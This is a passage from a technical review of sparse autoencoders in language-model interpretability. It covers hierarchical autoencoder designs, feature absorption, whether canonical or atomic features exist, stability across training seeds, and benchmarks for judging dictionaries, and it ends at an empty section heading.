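### Choosing latents one at a time

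Matching pursuit autoencoders, which Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, assume that a child is perpendicular to its parent but let siblings overlap. The encoder works in steps:

1. It takes the inner product of the activation with every decoder direction and selects the latent with the largest result.
2. It subtracts that latent's contribution, which leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent's direction.
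3. It repeats both steps on the remainder, up to a set number of times.

If the encoder selects the dog latent first, what remains of a labrador's activation is perpendicular to "dog", so the best second latent points along the part of "labrador" that "dog" doesn't cover. The parent and child are then perpendicular, as in Park and colleagues' theory.

If the dictionary also contains a latent along $d + l$, however, the encoder selects that latent first, because its inner product with a labrador's activation is 1.41, while the dog latent's is 1. Nothing then remains for the dog latent to reconstruct. Choosing the best single match first favors latents that resemble the whole activation, which may explain some of the method's results on real models.

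*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents each. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but it had significantly more absorption and splitting than plain TopK, and its latents were harder to interpret. On *SynthSAEBench*, it had also reconstructed well but recovered features poorly. However, in the original toy test by Costa and colleagues, where the data had the perpendicular structure that matching pursuit assumes, it learned a known hierarchy that Matryoshka and standard autoencoders could not.

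### General features first

Matryoshka autoencoders make no direct demand on angles. They choose several prefix lengths, such as the first 96 latents, the first 288 and so on up to the full dictionary, and minimise

$$\sum_{m}\|x - c - D_{1:m}z_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

where $D_{1:m}$ and $z_{1:m}$ contain only the first $m$ latents. Suppose the first prefix contains only the dog latent, with the labrador latent in a later one. If the dog latent fires on a labrador, the first prefix has a squared error of 1, because the labrador direction is missing. If it stays silent, the error is 2. The labrador latent can't help, since it isn't in that prefix, so absorption no longer comes free.

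In the Gemma results above, this reduced absorption from 0.220 to 0.015, far more than OrtSAE did. It also gave the highest score for bias removal. Explained variance fell from 0.843 to 0.811, and Korznikov and colleagues put the training overhead at about 50%.

Chanin objected that the original version relies on a narrow autoencoder learning a clean parent, which does not happen in the toy experiments. A short calculation shows the effect on the later latents. In Nabeshima's three clusters, 40% of the parent's inputs are at $p + c_1$, 40% are at $p + c_2$ and the rest are at $p$. The first prefix has one latent, which adds $p + a(c_1 + c_2)$ whenever the parent is active. That prefix's error, taken alone, is smallest when $a = 0.4$.

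The full dictionary then has to correct this. To turn $p + a(c_1 + c_2)$ into $p + c_1$, the first child latent must add $(1-a)c_1 - a c_2$. When neither child is present, the latents can't subtract the surplus $a(c_1 + c_2)$, and an error of $2a^2$ remains. The best value across both prefixes is $a = 1/3$. The parent latent then still contains a third of each child, and each child latent has a negative component along its sibling's feature that is half the size of the component along its own.

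No latent in this example fails to fire when it should, so the example shows hedging rather than the absorption that the first-letter test measures. The low absorption rate in Gemma is therefore compatible with the objection from the toy example. This parent latent is good enough for detecting dogs, but adding its direction to an activation would also add some of every breed. Real prefixes contain many more latents, which should reduce the mixing but not remove it, since *Feature Hedging* still found some in wide dictionaries.

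The loss also doesn't distinguish general features from common ones. The early latents go to whatever reduces the error most across all inputs. A rare parent, such as a family of obscure diseases, may therefore end up in the last part of the dictionary along with its children. Only the full reconstruction constrains the latents there, so the children can absorb the parent as in any other autoencoder.

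### Building the tree into the autoencoder

Tree SAE assigns each latent below the top level to a parent latent and sets the child's value to zero whenever the parent is inactive. It also requires each level, together with all levels above it, to reconstruct the activation. During training, it moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs have the most remaining error.

A labrador latent can be active only when its assigned parent, the dog latent, is also active, so complete absorption within an assigned pair is impossible. Partial absorption can still occur because the gate depends only on whether the parent's value is above zero. In the toy runs with varying strengths, a partly absorbed parent often had a small positive value, such as 0.22.

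Cao and colleagues found about as much absorption and splitting as in Matryoshka autoencoders, and better reconstruction than in either Matryoshka or TopK autoencoders. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time. However, more latents were dead than in other designs, which the researchers attribute to the rigid structure.

They also show that firing together is not enough to make one latent the parent of another. A latent that fired on 20% of tokens, with no meaning they could identify, counted as a parent of many unrelated latents. Another latent fired on words like "today" and "morning" but also fired faintly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared to be its child.

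To fix this, they train a probe for the inputs on which the child fires, and require both latents' decoder directions to be similar to the probe's direction. More pairs from Tree SAE passed this test than from any of the other designs. But the test alone can't rule out absorption. If the probe for labradors points along $d + l$, it has a cosine of 0.71 with the dog direction whether the labrador latent adds $l$ or $d + l$, so one still has to check that the dog latent fires.

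Cao and colleagues also offer a proof that their loss makes the parent contribute to the child's direction. It covers one parent and one child that together represent a single concept. If the two latents are perpendicular and can reconstruct the concept exactly, the ordinary loss is the same however the concept is divided between them, but the multi-level loss is lowest when the parent represents all of it and the child none. With many children, one direction can't match them all, so the parent's direction becomes something like their average, as it did for the Matryoshka parent.

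A tree gives each latent only one parent, but a feature can have several. For example, "Detroit" is an American city and also a word that starts with D. If the tree places the Detroit latent under "American city", the gate doesn't stop that latent from absorbing "starts with D".

H-SAE, from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), uses a top-level autoencoder to select a few parent latents, each of which activates its own small autoencoder of child latents. The loss includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that parents have to be useful without their children.

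H-SAE also penalises overlap, but between the encoder direction of one latent and the decoder direction of another. This rule is better than OrtSAE's when features overlap. An encoder that exactly separates two such features satisfies it, so the decoder can keep their true directions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) tests a configuration in which each parent has 16 children and only one of them can fire at a time. That fits a photograph of one dog, but not one of a labrador next to a poodle, which needs two children of the same parent to fire.

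### Which designs produce a hierarchy?

Grandien and colleagues compared H-SAE with matching pursuit, plain TopK, two kinds of Matryoshka autoencoder and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. One Matryoshka version nests dictionary sizes, as described above. The other nests sparsity levels, so it must reconstruct the activation from the 64 largest latent values, then the 128 largest and so on. They did not include Tree SAE in the comparison.

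The researchers passed only images through three existing models: CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B. H-SAE has a fixed tree, but for the other architectures they inferred the hierarchy afterwards. They made latent A the parent of latent B if at least 90% of B's total activation occurred when A was active. They then removed very small groups and latents with too many children.

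The first of their seven measures is how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, which indicates how specific the latent is. Two more measure whether children in the graph are more specific than their parents and whether siblings resemble each other. The other four measure how often a parent fires when its child does, how often the parent's value is at least as large as the child's, how often at least one child fires when the parent does, and whether the parent's value rises with that of its strongest child.

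The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP, where each autoencoder had about 6,140 latents and 64 active at a time.

| Autoencoder | Unexplained variance | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.110 | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.136 | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 0.107 | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.112 | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
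| Matching pursuit | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 0.115 | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Plain TopK already had children that were more specific than their parents and siblings that resembled each other. But children seldom fired alongside their parents, and the firing strengths of the two were poorly related. Nesting dictionary sizes improved these firing patterns but produced mostly abstract latents. Nesting sparsity levels gave the best overall result and the only deep hierarchy, although part of that depth may be duplication, since about 1,700 of its latents fired on largely the same inputs as a sibling.

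H-SAE did well on firing because its structure enforces it. But its children were usually less specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. For example, one parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, but its children had no visible connection to that theme. Matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction. It showed no hierarchy, probably because subtracting one latent's contribution makes the encoder unlikely to select a similar one.

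The zero for matching pursuit arises partly because the graph-building method links only latents that fire together. A different similarity measure did produce a graph for it, but the children were again less specific than their parents. The graph-building method also selects pairs in which the parent rarely fails to fire with the child, so the scores describe the pairs with the least complete absorption. All these criteria assume that the parent should fire with the child, which someone who defends absorption as an efficient code would dispute.

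Even among the selected pairs, Grandien and colleagues found what they call soft absorption. Every method that produced a hierarchy had a substantial number of parents whose values fell as their children's values rose. The identity for nested features predicts this when $t$ is between −1 and 0. The parent latent's value is then $z_p + t z_c$, which shrinks as the child gets stronger but doesn't have to reach zero. The researchers suggest that a less sparse code with consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

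The right answer depends heavily on what the dictionary is for. In one of the hierarchies, from an autoencoder trained on CLIP, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. This grouping would be a mistake in a photo collection, but it may describe CLIP correctly, because training on captions has placed these images close together in the model's activations.

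## Does a real model have one correct set of features?

If a network builds its activations from a fixed list of features, autoencoders trained on that network should find largely the same features. Researchers have checked this by comparing autoencoders that differ in size, random seed or training data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe such a list as a canonical set of units, which must be unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

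### Dictionaries of different sizes

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several. Bricken and colleagues had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Their larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Larger dictionaries also have latents for things that have none in smaller ones, such as individual chemical elements. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and the dictionary size needed to give it a latent. They described even their largest set of latents as incomplete.

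Leask and colleagues separated the two effects by moving latents between autoencoders, which they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

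Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. In GPT-2, adding latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Adding those above 0.7 tended to increase it, so the researchers swapped them in as groups, removing the old latents they resembled. As they moved through five dictionaries of increasing size, from 768 to 12,288 latents, adding and swapping both reduced the error on average. Adding raised L0, while swapping lowered it.

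The new latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but this is not evidence against a single correct list of features, since a dictionary of 768 latents could hardly contain everything on it. The swapped groups are more of a problem for a single list, because some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as if they were combinations of them.

Leask and colleagues studied this question by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

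The three directions in the decomposition can't fully describe Einstein, because they would describe Max Planck equally well. Where latents really are combinations, the sparsity penalty may have produced them, as it did for colours and shapes. The network could still have atomic features that these dictionaries failed to find.

### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the sixth MLP (one of the network's computing blocks) of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent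 as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of latents were shared between autoencoders trained with different seeds, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to explain. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired.

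Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could fire, and it rose with longer training. Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the low overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a universal list of what the model uses.

Their result can't show whether such a list exists, because training may fail to find it. They note that the loss has many local optima. In Nelson and colleagues' random-direction test, plain TopK runs disagreed even though the activations came from one known dictionary. With a better encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly.

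In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how consistently each latent reappears across runs. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With training ten times as long, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% still reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

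The unstable latents mattered less to the network. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose this ratio to make the comparison fairer, because the unstable latents fired less than half as often. Descriptions of the unstable latents also mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation more often.

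When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of the latents was stable, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. So the stability in the trained model reflects something the model has learned.

### Features without a single direction

Some properties vary in more than one dimension. Hue and days of the week, for example, both follow a circle. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents traced out a cycle of weekdays.

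Suppose a network stores hue as a point on a circle, $x = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. Four latents along $u$, $v$, $-u$ and $-v$ reconstruct every hue exactly, with at most two active. Rotating all four by the same angle gives another dictionary that does this. If all hues are equally common, the average L1 is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ for each of these dictionaries, so they all have the same loss. Eight evenly spaced latents reduce the average L1 to 1.05, and adding more brings it closer to 1, but rotating the latents together still doesn't change it.

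Comparing runs with a cosine threshold of 0.7 may not reveal this ambiguity, because the result depends on how many latents cover the circle. Any rotation of the four latents leaves each one within 45 degrees of an original, so its nearest cosine is at least 0.707 and it counts as shared. With three latents 120 degrees apart, a rotation of 60 degrees lowers every nearest cosine to 0.5, and all three count as different.

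Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders trained with different seeds may represent such features with different sets of straight directions. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* similarly argues that several sets of directions can validly represent a multidimensional concept, and that we should expect different seeds to produce different sets.

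Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Latents for the first 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, though the autoencoders did find the shared region. When several of these 20 features are active together, the autoencoder receives only their sum, which many pairs of directions in the plane can describe.

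The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable latents there spanned about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents, and they occupied a similar region from seed to seed. But that region has hundreds of dimensions, so this result doesn't show that each unstable latent belongs to a small circle or surface. The researchers accept that other causes may contribute.

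A model with this kind of ambiguity could still have one correct list of features if the entries can be planes or larger subspaces. Two runs that choose different directions within the hue plane would then have found the same feature. But the ambiguity rules out a correct list in which every feature has exactly one direction.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a list of single directions may exist after all, and that the disagreements between autoencoders are compatible with it. Their postulate is that a network's representation of every input $x$ is exactly

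$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ features, or atoms, and at most $K$ entries of $z(x)$ are positive, with the rest zero. The directions must also satisfy

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that two different codes never give the same activation.

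The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the data are rich, meaning that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths varied enough that a few smaller subspaces can't contain them all. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of one fixed size and sparsity, but this one allows both to vary, provided the competing dictionary is also well behaved in the sense above. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary must use at least $K$ latents on some inputs, and one with fewer than $M$ latents in total must use at least $2K$ on some inputs.

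The proof compares the atoms with the latents of a competing dictionary that uses at most $K'$ latents at a time. Any $K$ atoms span a $K$-dimensional space, and because of richness, a single group of $K'$ latents must cover that whole space. Rebuilding those $K$ atoms one by one therefore takes at most $K'$ different latents. If $K'$ is less than $2K$, a matching argument assigns each atom a different latent from those that rebuild it, so the competing dictionary has at least as many latents as there are atoms. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions, and they provide proofs checked in Lean.

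Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk. That takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", when "tree" alone would have been enough. This vocabulary also has as many words as one with just "tree" and "sidewalk".

The assumptions exclude most of the difficult cases in this debate. The earlier example of five colours and three shapes fails richness because two colours never appear together and strengths never vary. Those are also the reasons one latent per pair beats one latent per part there. If $K$ is at least 2, no finite set of activations is rich either, since each activation lies on a line of its own. The theorem therefore concerns all the inputs a network could receive, and it doesn't conflict with the result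 that a wide enough dictionary can use one latent per training example. The condition on $A$ also excludes circles, because three directions in one plane are linearly dependent. Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes can arise from which atoms are active together, even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. They report that small sets of latents reproduce such shapes for dates and colours.

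### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than $M$ and never reconstruct exactly. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible recovers atom $i$ whenever

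$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that some latent has nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms qualify. The theorem requires an appropriate sparsity limit and a minimum rate at which any two atoms appear apart.

Nested features break that last requirement, so a separate theorem covers them. It applies to families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Activations of the parent with the first child lie in one plane, activations of the parent with the second child lie in another, and the two planes meet along the parent's direction. Each child's direction remains ambiguous, as in the dog and labrador example, because the parent latent's value can be the parent's strength plus $t$ times the child's, for any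 $t \ge 0$.

Absorption needs a negative $t$, which would make the parent latent negative whenever the child is much stronger than the parent. The theorem assumes that such inputs occur, that the limit on active latents is high enough for every active atom, and that there is no reward for using fewer. Under these conditions, good dictionaries have a latent that fires whenever the parent is active. The BatchTopK experiment in *A is for Absorption* left open whether absorption would continue if enough latents could be active, and the theorem shows that it need not. With an L1 penalty or a tighter limit, the incentive to absorb returns. For nested features, the theory therefore guarantees one correct set of firing patterns, but it does not guarantee one correct set of directions.

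### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues predict that many latents in a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and that large enough dictionaries should have latents for both parents and children.

They tested these on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector for tasks such as search. The vectors have 3,072 dimensions in Gemini Embedding 2 and 4,096 in Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of about 90 million texts. The number of active latents rose from 32 in the smallest autoencoder to 128 in the largest.

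About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. The table also includes the controls. "New seed" is the share of latents with a match after retraining at the same size, and the last two columns show the results of the persistence test after retraining the smaller dictionary with 128 active latents.

| Latents | New seed, Gemini | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | 128 active, Gemini | 128 active, Nemotron |
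|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The headline figure is the highest among these three sizes. At 32,768 latents, less than half persisted, even though a latent needed a match in only two larger dictionaries. Much of that loss comes from the seed rather than the change in size, because retraining at the same size with a different seed preserved only 54.5%. Paulo and Belrose found a broadly similar 42% at this size with a stricter rule.

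Chance can't explain this match rate, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Persistent latents were also more common in the data, as the theory predicts, though this link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

The theory doesn't predict how many latents should persist, so finding 70% is encouraging, but 30% would also have been consistent with it. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $m$ = 4,096 latents, that expression is 64 when $\alpha$ is 2, and less than 2 when $\alpha$ is 1.05, which is closer to the way word frequencies fall. The constant of proportionality is unknown. Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations and regard the bound as loose.

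The threshold of 0.7 is also too low to distinguish an atom from a mixture. The absorbing labrador latent in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.71 with the clean labrador direction, so it would count as a match, and absorption could appear or disappear between sizes without affecting persistence. Matching latents by when they fire gave similar figures, 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron, but this method can't distinguish the two labrador latents either, because they fire on the same inputs.

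To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of their data. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of mixtures. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. This is a harder test than changing the seed, because each mixture emphasises different topics. But only two of the pairs had no data in common, and one of those two separated Wikipedia-based sources from the rest. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, since their directions depend on the overall variance of the data.

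For the third, Peng and colleagues used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. They picked the latent that best detected each category on one half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For Gemini with 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048, it fired on only 24%, and a separate latent for "ab" had appeared. With 131,072, the "a" latent fired on 95% again, and the "ab" latent remained.

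That return coincided with an increase from 32 to 128 active latents. When the researchers also gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may mainly come from too strict a limit on active latents. The result is therefore good evidence that parent latents survive when enough latents can fire, but weak evidence that a larger dictionary alone brings them back. The test with places is even weaker evidence of nesting, because the researchers asked about a city's country and continent in separate questions, so a parent latent and a child latent could both score well without ever firing on the same input.

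### Which dictionary contains the atoms?

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. For example, a "pet" atom might have the children "dog" and "cat". With room for one latent, the autoencoder learns "pet" with a little of each child. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn the parent and both children. The two-latent stage matches the disappearance of the general "a" latent.

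They apply this to a latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for these, and they describe the small dictionary's latent as a sum of those latents. This description treats the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms.

Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, describing latents from a large dictionary as sums of directions that resemble a small dictionary's latents. Both decompositions can work on the same features. "Red square" is exactly the sum of "red" and "square", while adding the latents for red squares, red circles and red triangles gives a direction close to "red", with a cosine of 0.87 if the color and shape features are all perpendicular. Being able to build one dictionary from another therefore doesn't show which is more basic.

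The answer depends on how the network uses the directions, which none of the three tests measures. A direction could persist across sizes and data because a phrase or topic is common, even if nothing later in the network responds to it separately. Embedding models are poorly suited to studying this because their output is compared with other texts rather than passed to further layers. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to.

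They also suggest that different models may share the same atoms. At a correlation threshold of 0.7 between firing patterns, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) matched between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. At 0.5, about 21% matched. This overlap shows that the models share some concepts, but it is far too small to show that they share the same list of concepts.

### Should agreement between runs come first?

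Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard requirement. If every run gives a different dictionary, other teams can't reproduce an explanation, and researchers have to interpret the latents again after retraining. Methods that remove or adjust particular latents also assume that those latents aren't artifacts of one run.

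They measure consistency with the MCC, this time between two learned dictionaries. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached an MCC of 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. When matched latents had similar directions, a language model also rated their descriptions as similar.

The average cosine of 0.80 contradicts Paulo and Belrose less than it seems to. An average includes poor matches at their partial similarity, while a threshold excludes them, and Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard L1 autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose L1 autoencoder had 81% stable latents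 at a similar L0 but explained less variance.

Song and colleagues argue that stability matters even to those who see a dictionary as merely a useful division of the activations, because a stable division is more useful to science. They accept that a single run is valuable for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured consistency. They also argue that mechanisms built from features that change between runs are hard to verify, in reply to the suggestion that researchers should concentrate on larger mechanisms instead.

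If a method recovers the same true directions in every run, its runs must agree, so when they disagree, at least one has failed. This holds strictly only when recovery is perfect and there is one latent per feature. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true direction may have a cosine of only about 0.8 with each other. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, with 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but consistency was only 0.77. The recovery score used the best latent for each feature, while the consistency score also counted the 80 spare latents, which could vary freely. Low consistency can therefore mean that the dictionary is too large, even if it contains every feature.

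High consistency is even weaker evidence of recovery, because different runs can produce the same error. For strictly nested features of fixed strength, the dictionary with absorption has the lowest standard loss, so perfect training would produce the same absorbing latents every time. Principal component analysis also gives identical directions whenever it runs on the same data, but few people would call them the network's features. Autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same seed. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all its autoencoders did, which may explain why other researchers had matched latents across its layers so successfully.

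Sparse autoencoders with similar dictionaries can still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M matched each other about as closely as Song and colleagues' did, but the sets of latents that fired on the same input overlapped far less. Two researchers using these autoencoders would therefore give quite different accounts of what is active in a given sentence.

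## How can a dictionary be judged without known features?

Two training runs can produce the same dictionary and both be wrong, so researchers also look for evidence outside the autoencoder. They compare latents with concepts that people have labelled, have a language model describe what a latent responds to, or change a latent and observe the network's output. Each test is a substitute for comparing the dictionary with the true features, which are unknown, and each can mislead when features overlap.

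Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight tests into a standard benchmark, *SAEBench*, and ran them on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. In the table, SCR stands for spurious correlation removal and TPP for targeted probe perturbation.

| Test | What the researchers do | What counts as a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and check the network's predictions | Nothing in particular, since only the whole reconstruction matters |
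| Automatic interpretation | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description where it fires | A pattern that a short description can capture |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on one or a few latents | A concept that people have labelled |
| Absorption | Look for words where a first-letter probe works but the letter's main latents fail | A property that a trained probe can read |
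| RAVEL | Copy latent values from one city to another to change a single fact | An attribute that can change while others stay fixed |
| Unlearning | Force latents that fire on biology text to negative values, then test the model's knowledge | A body of knowledge that the model can lose by itself |
| SCR | Zero the latents for a misleading cue in a biased classifier | A concept that a few latents contain completely |
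| TPP | Zero the latents for one class and check the probes for every class | A class that shares no latents with other classes |

Loss recovered compares three errors in predicting the next word: $H_{\text{orig}}$ with the original activation, $H^*$ with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ with zeros in place of the activation. The score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

If zeros raise the error from 2 to 10 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.4, the score is 0.95, so a score can be high even when the reconstruction noticeably increases the error. Any two dictionaries with identical reconstructions also get the same score, as the dog and labrador codes do with and without absorption. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes good reconstruction as necessary for a good dictionary, and Karvonen and colleagues agree but add that it is not sufficient.

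### Human labels and probes

Sparse probing selects the latents whose average values differ most between inputs with and without a concept. Suppose again that a quarter of inputs contain a labrador, a quarter contain another dog and half contain no dog. If the dog and labrador latents both fire on labradors, the dog latent alone correctly classifies every input as dog or no dog. Under absorption, the dog latent averages 0.5 on dogs and the labrador latent averages 0.71, so the method picks the labrador latent and classifies only 75% of inputs correctly. A probe that uses both latents scores 100% with or without absorption, so the test detects absorption only if it uses very few latents.

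A supervised probe could also serve as a reference, because its direction comes from labels rather than a sparsity penalty. One simple probe is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on the rest. For labradors, the first average is $d + l$ and the second is $d/3$, since a third of the remaining inputs contain another dog. The difference, $\tfrac{2}{3}d + l$, has a cosine of 0.98 with the absorbing latent's direction but only 0.83 with $l$. By this measure, the autoencoder with absorption represents "labrador" more accurately than the one without.

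The result reverses if the researcher compares labradors only with other dogs, because the difference is then exactly $l$. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups also points along $l$, even when trained on all the inputs, because other dogs are the inputs hardest to distinguish from labradors. The supposed ground truth therefore depends on the comparison inputs and the type of probe.

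Features that tend to occur together cause the same problem. In the earlier example of two correlated features, the difference between averages was $(1, 0.33)$, so a probe for the first feature would include part of the second. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. But the latent fired mainly on punctuation; the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe trained directly on the activations also responded most to punctuation.

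The labels can be wrong too. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that often marked sentences as ungrammatical when they were labeled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the labels.

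Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose labels that match a known computation. Earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The relevant attributes are the name to predict, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, the researchers subtracted the overall average activation from the average activation for sentences with that value. They generated the sentences from templates, so they could vary each attribute separately and avoid most of the mixing between attributes that natural text would cause.

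This is a stronger test than an arbitrary list of concepts, but few tasks have such a well-understood mechanism. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the attributes themselves, and that an autoencoder might represent the task differently and equally well.

### Descriptions of latents

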